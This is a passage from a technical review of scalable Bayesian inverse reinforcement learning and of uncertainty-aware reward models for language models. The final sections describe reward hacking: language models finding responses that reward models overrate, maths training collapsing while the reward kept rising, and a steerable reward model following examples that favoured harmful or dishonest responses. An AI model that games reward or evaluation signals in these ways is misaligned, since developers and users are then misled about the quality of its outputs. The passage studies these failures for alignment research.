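Iterative solvers keep all the inputs and improve a rough solution to the GP's equations step by step. Each step only multiplies the covariance matrix by a vector, so the computer can calculate covariances as needed instead of storing the whole matrix. Wang, Pleiss and colleagues (2019) used this approach in *Exact Gaussian Processes on a Million Data Points* to train a GP on over a million points in less than two hours on several graphics processors (GPUs).

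Noack and colleagues have since fitted exact GPs to more than 10 million points. Their kernels can make the covariance of two inputs exactly zero, and the computer skips the zeros. This saves a lot of computation only if most pairs of the function's values are unrelated, so part of the saving comes from an assumption in the prior.

Rathore, Frangella and colleagues (2025) appear to have run the largest GP fit that uses the full covariance matrix. In *Turbocharging Gaussian Process Inference with Approximate Sketch-and-Project*, they predicted the length of 331 million New York taxi rides from nine features. On smaller data sets, they drew 64 samples from the posterior to measure how well it captured uncertainty. They didn't have enough memory to do this for the 331 million rides, so they report only the prediction error. A value learner that also had to go without uncertainty estimates would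 lose its main reason for using a GP.

Sparse methods have scaled further. *Input Dependent Sparse Gaussian Processes* (2021) fits a billion taxi records with 50 inducing points, using a neural network to position them separately for each input. In *GraphGP*, Dodge, Frank and Clark (2026) handle nearly a billion points on one GPU by making each value depend directly on only a few dozen neighbours, though they timed only the basic operations and did not fit a full regression.

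### Overconfidence from unfinished computation

Suppose the learner uses the kernel from the earlier café example, with a variance of 1 and a length-scale of 10 people, and places its only inducing point at a café with 5 people. The crudest sparse methods calculate every variance through the inducing points. Before seeing any data, the learner would then give the reward of a café with 30 people a standard deviation of 0.04 instead of the prior's 1, so it would be almost certain that Ana is indifferent to that café.

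Better methods, including Titsias's, put the missing variance back, but some error remains. *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes* (Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues, 2022) points out that an approximate posterior ignores the uncertainty that comes from limited computation. *Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* (2024) calls overconfidence a central pathology of these approximations.

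Wenger and colleagues' remedy is to treat unfinished computation like missing data. Their posterior variance has one part for the limited data and another for the limited computation, and the second part shrinks as the solver runs. With fixed kernel settings, such methods provably avoid overconfidence. But they can be too cautious. *Calibrated Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* (2024) reports that with one popular solver, the estimate is typically much closer to the truth than the posterior's width suggests. A value learner with this fault would ask Ana more questions than necessary, which is better than asking too few.

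### Planning for every candidate reward

Comparisons between outcomes need no planning, but the Boltzmann likelihood for demonstrations depends on Q-values, which change whenever the reward does. PolicyWalk, a sampler Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, takes a random walk through the space of rewards. At each step it changes the reward slightly, finds the new optimal policy and its Q-values, and uses the prior and the likelihood to decide whether to keep the change. It starts each search for the optimal policy from the previous one, which saves time if the policy has hardly changed.

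A run of 10,000 steps therefore involves solving 10,000 planning problems. In a town with four places, this takes moments. In a complicated environment, a neural network may have to learn the Q-values by trial and error. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) notes that a single training run can easily take hours. At one hour each, 10,000 training runs would take about 14 months. Using more computers helps only partly, because each step starts from the result of the last one.

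A run may also need far more than 10,000 steps, because successive samples are nearly identical. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, collected a million samples from PolicyWalk for a grid of nine cells. A Dirichlet process prior adds more computation because every cluster has its own reward. The sampler that sorted 20 objectworld demonstrations over 500 sweeps had to try a new reward for each demonstration in each sweep. That required solving 10,000 planning problems, not counting any work to adjust existing clusters.

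Mandyam and colleagues avoid planning during sampling with KD-BIRL, but only because they have earlier tasks with known rewards.

### From Q-values back to rewards

The most successful way to avoid repeated planning is to guess the Q-values and calculate the reward from them. The reward is the Q-value minus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, which is the same formula that makes almost any behaviour look rational.

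Suppose the learner guesses that Ana's best option is worth 1.62 at home, 1.8 in the square and 2 in the café, where her outing ends. With γ = 0.9, these values give the coffee lover's rewards: 1.62 − 0.9 × 1.8 = 0 at home, 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 0 in the square, and 2 in the café.

Computing Q-values from rewards is slow because each Q-value depends on later ones, which may depend on it. Value iteration, a standard planning method, updates all the Q-values in repeated sweeps, each of which multiplies the largest possible error by γ. Cutting the error a thousandfold takes 66 sweeps if γ is 0.9 and 688 if it is 0.99. Computing rewards from Q-values takes one sweep, whatever γ is.

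Bajgar and colleagues (2024) use this in a sampler called ValueWalk. It proposes a set of Q-values, calculates the rewards they imply, and then gets the likelihood from the Q-values and the prior from the rewards. The factor det(I − γP) corrects for how this calculation stretches some regions and shrinks others. Here P holds the probabilities of moving from each state and action to the next under the best policy. Because these calculations are simple, the sampler can also work out which direction increases the posterior, which lets it take much longer steps than a random walk.

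Bajgar and colleagues measured how long each method took to produce one effective sample, the equivalent of one independent draw from the posterior. The table shows how long a thousand would take at those speeds. One column is for a version of PolicyWalk that also takes long steps but still samples rewards.

| Cells in the grid | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk with long steps | ValueWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
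| 9 | 14 minutes | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 36 | 2.5 hours | 70 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 144 | 68 hours | 5 hours | 13 minutes |

In the largest grid, longer steps make the sampler about 13 times faster, and working with Q-values makes it another 24 times faster. In the smallest grid, tests found no significant difference between the two methods' posteriors, so the speedup did not reduce accuracy.

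ValueWalk is still slow on larger problems. It took 2 to 19 hours on simulated control tasks such as Lunar Lander, where a function with many parameters produces the Q-values. In these tasks it samples rewards only at chosen states, and Bajgar and colleagues suggest fitting a GP to those samples to estimate the rewards at other states. Doing this with many states would also require the covariance matrix computations.

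### One set of Q-values for many rewards

In 2021, Chan and van der Schaar introduced a faster method called AVRIL. It uses variational inference, which searches a simple family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior. One neural network gives a mean and a variance for the reward in each state, and a second gives a single set of Q-values. AVRIL trains both networks together with an objective that favors accurate predictions of the demonstrations, a reward distribution close to a GP prior, and consistency between the two networks. It needs no planning, and it finished in 1 to 5 minutes on the tasks that took ValueWalk hours.

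However, one set of Q-values implies only one reward. Suppose again that the learner can't tell whether Ana comes for the coffee or for her friend in the square. A true posterior includes a reward of 2 for the café alone, a reward of 1.8 for the square alone, and everything in between. AVRIL has to use one set of Q-values, such as one that implies 1 for the café and 0.9 for the square, and its distribution then stays near those rewards. Chan and van der Schaar themselves call learning a policy and a distribution together "theoretically suspect", and they suggest that later work seek more exact methods or bounds on the error.

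In the nine-cell grid, AVRIL's posterior was so narrow that the true rewards of both the goal and the obstacle were extremely unlikely under it. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) tried a variational method of this kind for choosing questions and found its uncertainty estimates unreliable (*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Most of this criticism comes from researchers developing rival methods, but the cause they identify follows directly from AVRIL's design.

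### A distribution over Q-values

Q-based Variational IRL (QVIRL), which Bajgar and colleagues published in August 2026, is also variational but keeps a distribution over Q-values. A neural network gives each Q-value a mean and a standard deviation, and a kernel gives the correlations between Q-values. The correlations are essential because a person's behavior in a state depends only on the differences between its Q-values, so those differences can be estimated precisely even when the individual values are uncertain.

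Calculating rewards from Q-values requires the maximum of several uncertain Q-values, and the maximum of normal variables is not normal. QVIRL replaces it with a normal variable that has approximately the right mean and variance. For example, the maximum of two independent standard normal variables has a mean of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.83. With more than two actions, the method takes the maximum of the first two, then of that result and the third, and so on. It can then calculate the distribution of each reward without sampling.

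Bajgar and colleagues compared three methods on 100 random grids of 64 cells, each with five demonstrations of at most five steps. They used 5,000 samples from ValueWalk as the reference for the true posterior. Returns are scaled so that a random policy earns 0 and the best possible return is 100.

| Method | True rewards inside the 90% interval | Return from planning with the mean reward |
|---|---|---|
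| ValueWalk | 89% | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 90% | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 52% | −22.2 |

QVIRL's intervals were about as reliable as the reference's, and its policies were only slightly worse. AVRIL's intervals missed almost half of the true rewards, and acting on its mean reward would have been worse than acting at random. A GP-style prior over rewards is meant to preserve uncertainty where evidence is lacking, but AVRIL's approximation removed much of that uncertainty.

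AVRIL's results also depend heavily on how strongly it forces its two networks to agree. In a nine-cell grid, raising this setting from 0.2 to 0.5 collapsed the posterior almost to a point in eight cells, while lowering it to 0.1 essentially returned the prior. For the 100 grids, Bajgar and colleagues gave AVRIL an advantage by using the setting whose results best matched the reference on separate test grids.

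QVIRL is also the first Bayesian IRL method trained on raw pixels. With 20 demonstrations per Atari game, it scored 19.7 at Pong and 701 at Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that estimates only one set of Q-values, scored 20.0 and 740. Training QVIRL on one GPU took about 90 minutes for Pong and 7 hours for Space Invaders.

QVIRL predicted the Pong expert's moves with an average log-probability of −2.09, compared with −12.43 for IQ-Learn. Both scored worse than guessing evenly among the six actions in the standard version of Pong, which would score −1.79, so QVIRL's advantage was mainly that it was less confident when it was wrong. These games also had no reference posterior, so the results don't show whether QVIRL's reward intervals remain reliable at this scale. The prior took considerable design work. Its kernel combined image patches, motion and screen layout, with weights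 that the researchers set separately for each game.

### Planning for the worst plausible rewards

A posterior is useful partly because it lets a machine plan cautiously. In a small grid from the 2026 paper, the machine knows every reward except that of one cell, which lies on a shortcut to the goal. If it uses the mean for the unknown reward, the shortcut is worth 8.0 and the long way 5.2, so it takes the shortcut. If it subtracts two standard deviations from that mean, the shortcut is worth 2.7, so it takes the long way.

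In the 100 random grids, Bajgar and colleagues tested a similar rule called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). The machine chose the policy with the best average return over the worst tenth of outcomes under its own posterior. They then calculated this policy's return in the worst tenth of cases under the reference posterior and under the true reward.

| Method | Return in worst tenth: ordinary plan | Cautious plan | Return under true reward: ordinary plan | Cautious plan |
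|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 59.9 | 62.1 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| QVIRL | 49.0 | 49.7 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| AVRIL | −86.3 | 14.0 | −22.2 | 36.7 |

With QVIRL, cautious planning lowered true return by about four points and improved the worst cases by less than one point, which is well within the margin of error. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL describes the extremes of the posterior less accurately than its mean, and cautious planning depends on the extremes. Cautious planning helped a great deal with AVRIL, but only because the ordinary plan was so bad.

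The optimal policy for the true reward scored −4.1 in the worst tenth of cases. It passes through cells the demonstrations never reached, some of which could be very bad under the posterior. A cautious machine avoids such cells, so it can miss good outcomes until someone gives it more evidence.

*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) uses the posterior to decide when to ask for that evidence. For each reward sampled from the posterior, the robot calculates how much its current policy would lose from each starting state compared with the best policy for that reward. It then takes a high percentile of the losses for each state and asks for help in the state where this percentile is highest. It stops asking when the highest percentile falls below a chosen threshold.

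In simulation this reduced losses faster than asking where the person's action was hardest to predict. But both the choice of questions and the stopping rule depend on the posterior being wide enough. If it is too narrow, every plausible loss looks small and the robot stops asking too early. In the 2026 tests where questions were chosen by how much they would reveal about the reward, AVRIL stopped improving after about 10 questions, while QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk.

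### Simulated people who fit the model

QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the truth 90% of the time under nearly ideal conditions. The simulated experts followed the Boltzmann rule exactly, the learner knew their β, and the rewards came from the same normal distribution that the learner used as its prior. Exact Bayesian intervals have the right coverage on average under these conditions, so the test measures how closely QVIRL approximates Bayes' rule, not how well it protects against misspecification.

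If the behavioural model is wrong, computing the posterior more accurately can still give the wrong answer. The learner that ignored the ticks on Ana's lunch forms would infer that she preferred the sandwich whenever it was already ticked, and a better sampler would lead it to that conclusion sooner.

Bajgar and colleagues tested one error in the behavioural model. They trained QVIRL with the wrong β, on experts ranging from almost random to almost perfect. With few demonstrations, it did best when β was set too low, which treats the expert as less reliable than she was. In general, a slight underestimate did less harm than an overestimate. But they measured the probability the learner gave to the best action, and a learner can predict actions well from a wrong reward. A wrong β is also one of the mildest errors, since with unlimited data it only rescales the reward.

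Chan and van der Schaar tested AVRIL on intensive-care records of when doctors put patients on ventilators and gave them antibiotics. AVRIL matched decisions it hadn't seen at least about as well as the other methods. It also inferred a higher reward for ventilation when a patient's blood oxygen was low, which makes medical sense. But nobody knows the doctors' true reward function, so we can't use these records to check whether AVRIL's intervals contained it.

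A more direct test would use people whose rewards the researchers know, such as the drivers in Levine and colleagues' experiment, who were told to slow down near police cars. The researchers could then count how often the learner's intervals contained the known reward despite the drivers' mistakes. The papers on AVRIL, ValueWalk and QVIRL report no such test.

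## Do uncertainty-aware reward models protect language models?

An uncertainty-aware reward model gives each response from a language model a score and an estimate of how wrong that score could be. Training can then avoid responses whose scores are unreliable. This can help if the reward model has learned from too few comparisons, but not if all the comparisons contain the same mistake.

### How a reward model learns

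People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. A language model turns each response into a long list of numbers called an embedding, and the developer adds a final layer that turns the embedding into one score, r. Training adjusts the network to make people's choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model.

The developer can use the reward model's scores to pick the best of several responses, or to train the language model by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. As Zeng and colleagues explain, the best policy then multiplies each response's original probability by a weight proportional to exp(r / β), where r is the response's score. If β is 0.1 and the reward model overrates a response by 0.5, the response's probability relative to the others becomes about 148 times what it should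 be. Reward hacking occurs when training finds responses that score highly but people don't want. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as a problem of decision-making under model misspecification, which can arise even if the reward model fits its comparisons well.

A large network can represent a huge range of reward functions, so its hypothesis space is rarely too narrow in the way Ana's coffee-only model was. But the human comparisons used to train it cover only a tiny fraction of possible responses, the embedding may not capture what matters, and one score has to represent the preferences of many people. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models on human comparisons of conversations. None reached 0.74 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding four features (length, toxicity, refusals and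 similarity to the prompt) raised the best result to 0.84. A program can calculate all four from the text, so the information was already in the networks' input, but they had not learned to use it.

### A Bayesian last layer

The simplest Bayesian version keeps the embedding z fixed and treats only the last layer as unknown. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of common methods by researchers at ETH Zurich, sets it out as follows:

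1. The score is r = θᵀz, and the weights θ have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance 1/λ.
2. The learner finds the most probable weights given the comparisons.
3. It approximates the posterior by a Gaussian centred on those weights, with the same curvature as the true posterior at that point. This is a Laplace approximation.
4. The standard deviation of a response's score is then √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

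The matrix H measures the curvature:

H = λI + Σ w (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses. The weight w is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the choice, so close comparisons get the most weight.

Suppose the embedding has only two numbers, λ is 1, and the training data contain 400 close comparisons between responses that differ only in the first number, by 1. Each comparison has a weight of 0.25, so H has 101 and 1 on its diagonal. A response with embedding (1, 0) has a standard deviation of 0.10, while one with embedding (0, 1) keeps the prior's standard deviation of 1.0, so the uncertainty is high where the comparisons contain no information. But the missing-feature problem remains, because if a correct answer and a subtly wrong one have the same embedding, they get the same score and the same uncertainty.

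To save computation, *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in leaving out w. Since w is never above 0.25, each comparison then counts at least four times as much as it should, which at least halves the standard deviation where data are plentiful. The intervals in its tests extend half of this reduced standard deviation on either side of the score, so they are not ordinary 95% credible intervals.

### Ensembles and Gaussian process heads

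An ensemble estimates uncertainty as the standard deviation of the scores from several reward models. *RewardUQ* tests one ensemble of 20 small networks that share a fixed embedding, and another of eight sets of LoRA adapters, which are small trainable changes throughout the language model. One penalty keeps each model near its random starting point to keep the models different. Another keeps their scores near zero. Without it, two models could agree on every comparison but give scores that always differ by 5, which would look like uncertainty. A fourth method, dropout, uses one network and randomly switches off some of its units on each of 20 passes.

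None of these methods is strictly nonparametric. A Bayesian linear head has a fixed number of weights and is the same as a Gaussian process with a linear kernel on the embeddings. An ensemble is a finite set of networks, each of finite size, and the networks need not be samples from any posterior.

A Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel on the embeddings would qualify. *Large language models as uncertainty-calibrated optimizers for experimental discovery* (2025) uses such a "deep kernel" to choose chemistry experiments:

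k(g(x), g(x′))

where g is the network that produces the embedding. The uncertainty returns to its prior level for embeddings far from the data. However, a deep kernel can't separate two texts with the same embedding either. If training also changes g, it can move dissimilar responses together, which lowers the uncertainty without any new evidence. *RewardUQ* does not test a Gaussian process head.

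### How often the uncertainty is right

*RewardUQ* trained its four methods on three datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested them on a separate benchmark, RewardBench. Some runs started from general language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and others from models already trained on about 26 million comparisons.

A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two scores don't overlap. For example, scores of 1 ± 0.3 and 0 ± 0.3 give a confident prediction that people prefer the first response, with a probability between 60% and 83%. The main measure rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones.

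The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it after training on the smallest set. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. With general starting models, both methods that relied on a fixed embedding did worse than those that could change the network. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence, because confident mistakes declined more slowly than confident correct predictions increased as models grew.

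Predicted probabilities were usually within 0.1 of the observed frequencies on average. Errors in the bounds on those probabilities were typically below 0.04, though one ensemble did much worse at 32 billion parameters. The result for the bounds is weak evidence, because the measure penalises only bounds that exclude the observed frequency, so bounds of 0% and 100% would always have an error of zero.

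A more serious limitation is that nobody had searched for responses that would fool these reward models. Suppose 100 responses are equally good, and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Intervals of ±0.98 around the scores contain the true reward for about 95 of them. But the highest-scoring response is overrated by 1.25 on average, so its interval usually excludes the true reward. A learner with the correct prior would shrink the scores to correct for this, but nobody has that prior for every response a language model could write. *RewardUQ* deliberately leaves out reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether its intervals remain reliable when a language model is trained to maximize the scores.

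### Inferring preferences from examples

A reward model can also infer what someone wants from examples supplied when it is used. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, train a network to read several example comparisons and then judge a new pair. For each response, the network outputs a utility and an amount of evidence. The difference in utility gives the predicted probability μ that people prefer the first response, and the evidence for the two responses determines a concentration τ. The posterior for the true probability is

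Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ)

If μ is 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.18 when τ is 4 and 0.04 when τ is 99.

Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises departures from a uniform distribution, with a penalty weight of λ/N for N examples. Hong, Tang and Wang prove that the best output for a single training comparison is

μ = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ), τ = 2 + N/λ

This is the posterior that Bayes' rule would give after N/λ identical answers about the same pair. With their preferred λ of 0.1, one example gives a probability of 92% and 16 examples give 99.4%. The formula does not depend on whether the examples are relevant or agree with one another. The network may learn to give less confident predictions when similar training comparisons have conflicting labels, but the schedule the designers chose still limits how confident those predictions can become.

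The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, a set of difficult comparisons, when the researchers gave the same examples to an ordinary reward model.

| Examples | Steerable model | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 70.2% |
| 1 | 60.5% | 69.6% |
| 8 | 67.6% | 67.8% |
| 64 | 70.8% | 67.8% |

The steerable model makes good use of the examples, but it needs 64 of them to match an ordinary model that has none. Its advantage is that it can adapt. When the researchers reversed the labels on some examples, the model reversed its judgements in roughly the same proportion. The two proportions differed by an average of 0.099 with 8 examples and 0.076 with 64. In a similar test with 32 examples, removing the penalty raised the difference from 0.10 to 0.25.

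This flexibility also lets the model follow bad examples. It predicted reversed labels with up to 89% accuracy, including labels that favoured harmful or dishonest responses. The steering tests measure only μ, so they don't show whether τ is low when the model is wrong.

### Disagreement between people

Uncertainty about a score is different from disagreement about it. More labels reduce the first but not the second. Some reward models represent disagreement by giving each response a mean r and a standard deviation s, so that people prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability

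Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that doubling every r and every s leaves all these probabilities the same, so comparisons alone can't determine how much people disagree. They add two labels per response, one for whether its value exceeds a low threshold and one for whether it exceeds a high threshold. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, a response with r = 1 and s = 1 exceeds the low one 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time. For a response with r = 2 and s = 2, the figures are 84% and 69%, so the high threshold distinguishes the two cases.

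After training on about 8,000 comparisons, the ordinary reward model scored 71.7% on RewardBench, the version with a variance scored 73.2%, and the versions with thresholds scored 78.4% to 82.1%. However, the threshold labels came from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek's language models. The other two methods did not have this information, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from modelling disagreement.

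A single mean and standard deviation also can't show that people fall into groups with different standards. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) fit a mixture of Bradley-Terry rankings to human answers from the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a runaway car should spare. They used a Dirichlet process prior, truncated at five rankings. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, favored children and pregnant women. A second component, with 26%, favored doctors and executives instead, and a third had the remaining 15%.

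They mainly studied the choices of seven language models, which developers also use as judges. Suppose a model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. If its choices came from a single scale with the same independent noise for every option, it would pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. In nearly all their tests, the models broke this rule by more than sampling error could explain. Mixtures usually predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking did.

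The extra rankings don't always represent different values, though. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared city populations, Denver ranked third of 50 cities in two components and 41st in the largest. Some fits also used almost all five components. In simulations, the method recovered up to four components well but did worse with five.

### Optimising against an uncertain score

The usual way to use uncertainty is to be pessimistic about it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several common rules are limits or approximations of one formula:

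effective reward = −β log E[exp(−r / β)]

The average is over the reward model's uncertainty, and β is again the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. A very large β gives the mean score, and a very small one gives the worst score. In between, the effective reward is roughly the mean score minus 1/(2β) times the variance.

Suppose five reward models score three responses, and β is 1.

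| Response | Five scores | Mean | Effective reward | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 3, −2 | 2.0 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| B | 1.5 from each | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 3 from each | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Pessimism correctly avoids A if the one model that gives it a low reward is accurate. But if C is a bad response that all five models overrate, pessimism gives C the highest reward too.

Some experiments found benefits. Fang and colleagues used their reward models to train a small language model, and scored the results with a larger reward model. The version with thresholds stayed stable throughout training. When they instead picked the best of several responses, ranking them by a lower quantile of the reward gave better results than ranking by a higher one. Using the lower quantile penalises responses that people disagree about, which helped here but could also suppress a good answer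 that is controversial.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises responses with unusual embeddings. It derives the penalty from pessimism about uncertain directions, much as the Bayesian linear head does, and presents it as effective against reward hacking. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), experiments confirm that ensembles often reduce reward hacking, especially if their members differ before they learn from comparisons. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a finding that ensembles of LoRA adapters worked better than ensembles of linear heads. This makes sense, because linear heads on one embedding all miss whatever the embedding misses.

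In Fang and colleagues' experiment, the plain Gaussian model also estimated a variance, but the policy trained with it quickly degraded because of reward hacking. A variance estimate alone therefore doesn't protect the policy.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on maths problems using the combined judgements of several models as the reward. Accuracy improved at first and then fell, while the reward kept rising. Using several judges made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse, which also occurred with a single judge. The paper suggests that the language model found strategies that worked on all the judges. If so, there would have been little disagreement between them to penalise.

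*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* also cites two earlier negative results. Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging does not remove errors that an ensemble's members share. Gleave and Irving found that choosing new comparisons by ensemble disagreement was no better than choosing them at random, so disagreement did not reliably identify where more labels would help.

Hong, Tang and Wang tested their steerable model as a reward for maths training, multiplying each response's utility by its evidence. Accuracy rose from 37.2% before training to a peak of 53.8%, compared with peaks of 51.4% with an ordinary reward model and 50.4% with a program that checked the answers. This is encouraging, but peak accuracies don't show whether there was a later collapse like the one in the experiment with several judges.

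### Errors that every labeller shares

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) helps explain why ensembles work only some of the time. It proves that optimising a reward model also improves the true reward if the two are close enough on average over the original model's responses, and that averaging several reward models can bring them closer. But averaging reduces only the errors that differ between the models. If each model has a shared error of 1 and an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the typical error of one model is 1.41. Averaging five models lowers it to 1.10, and averaging 100 lowers it only to 1.00.

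Suppose people see a careful answer and a confident answer that contains a mistake, and 70% prefer the confident one because they miss the mistake. After 10,000 labels, the posterior gives a 95% probability that the confident answer's reward is 0.80 to 0.89 higher. A Gaussian process, a Bayesian last layer and an ensemble would all agree, because they learn from the same labels. People likewise preferred what looked right when they judged the robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball.

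Finding such an error requires evidence from outside the labels, such as an expert's check or a test with known answers. The researchers in the maths experiment could detect the collapse only because they had the correct answers. Fang and colleagues judged their policies with another reward model, so if that model shared an error with the ones they were testing, reward hacking would have looked like improvement.
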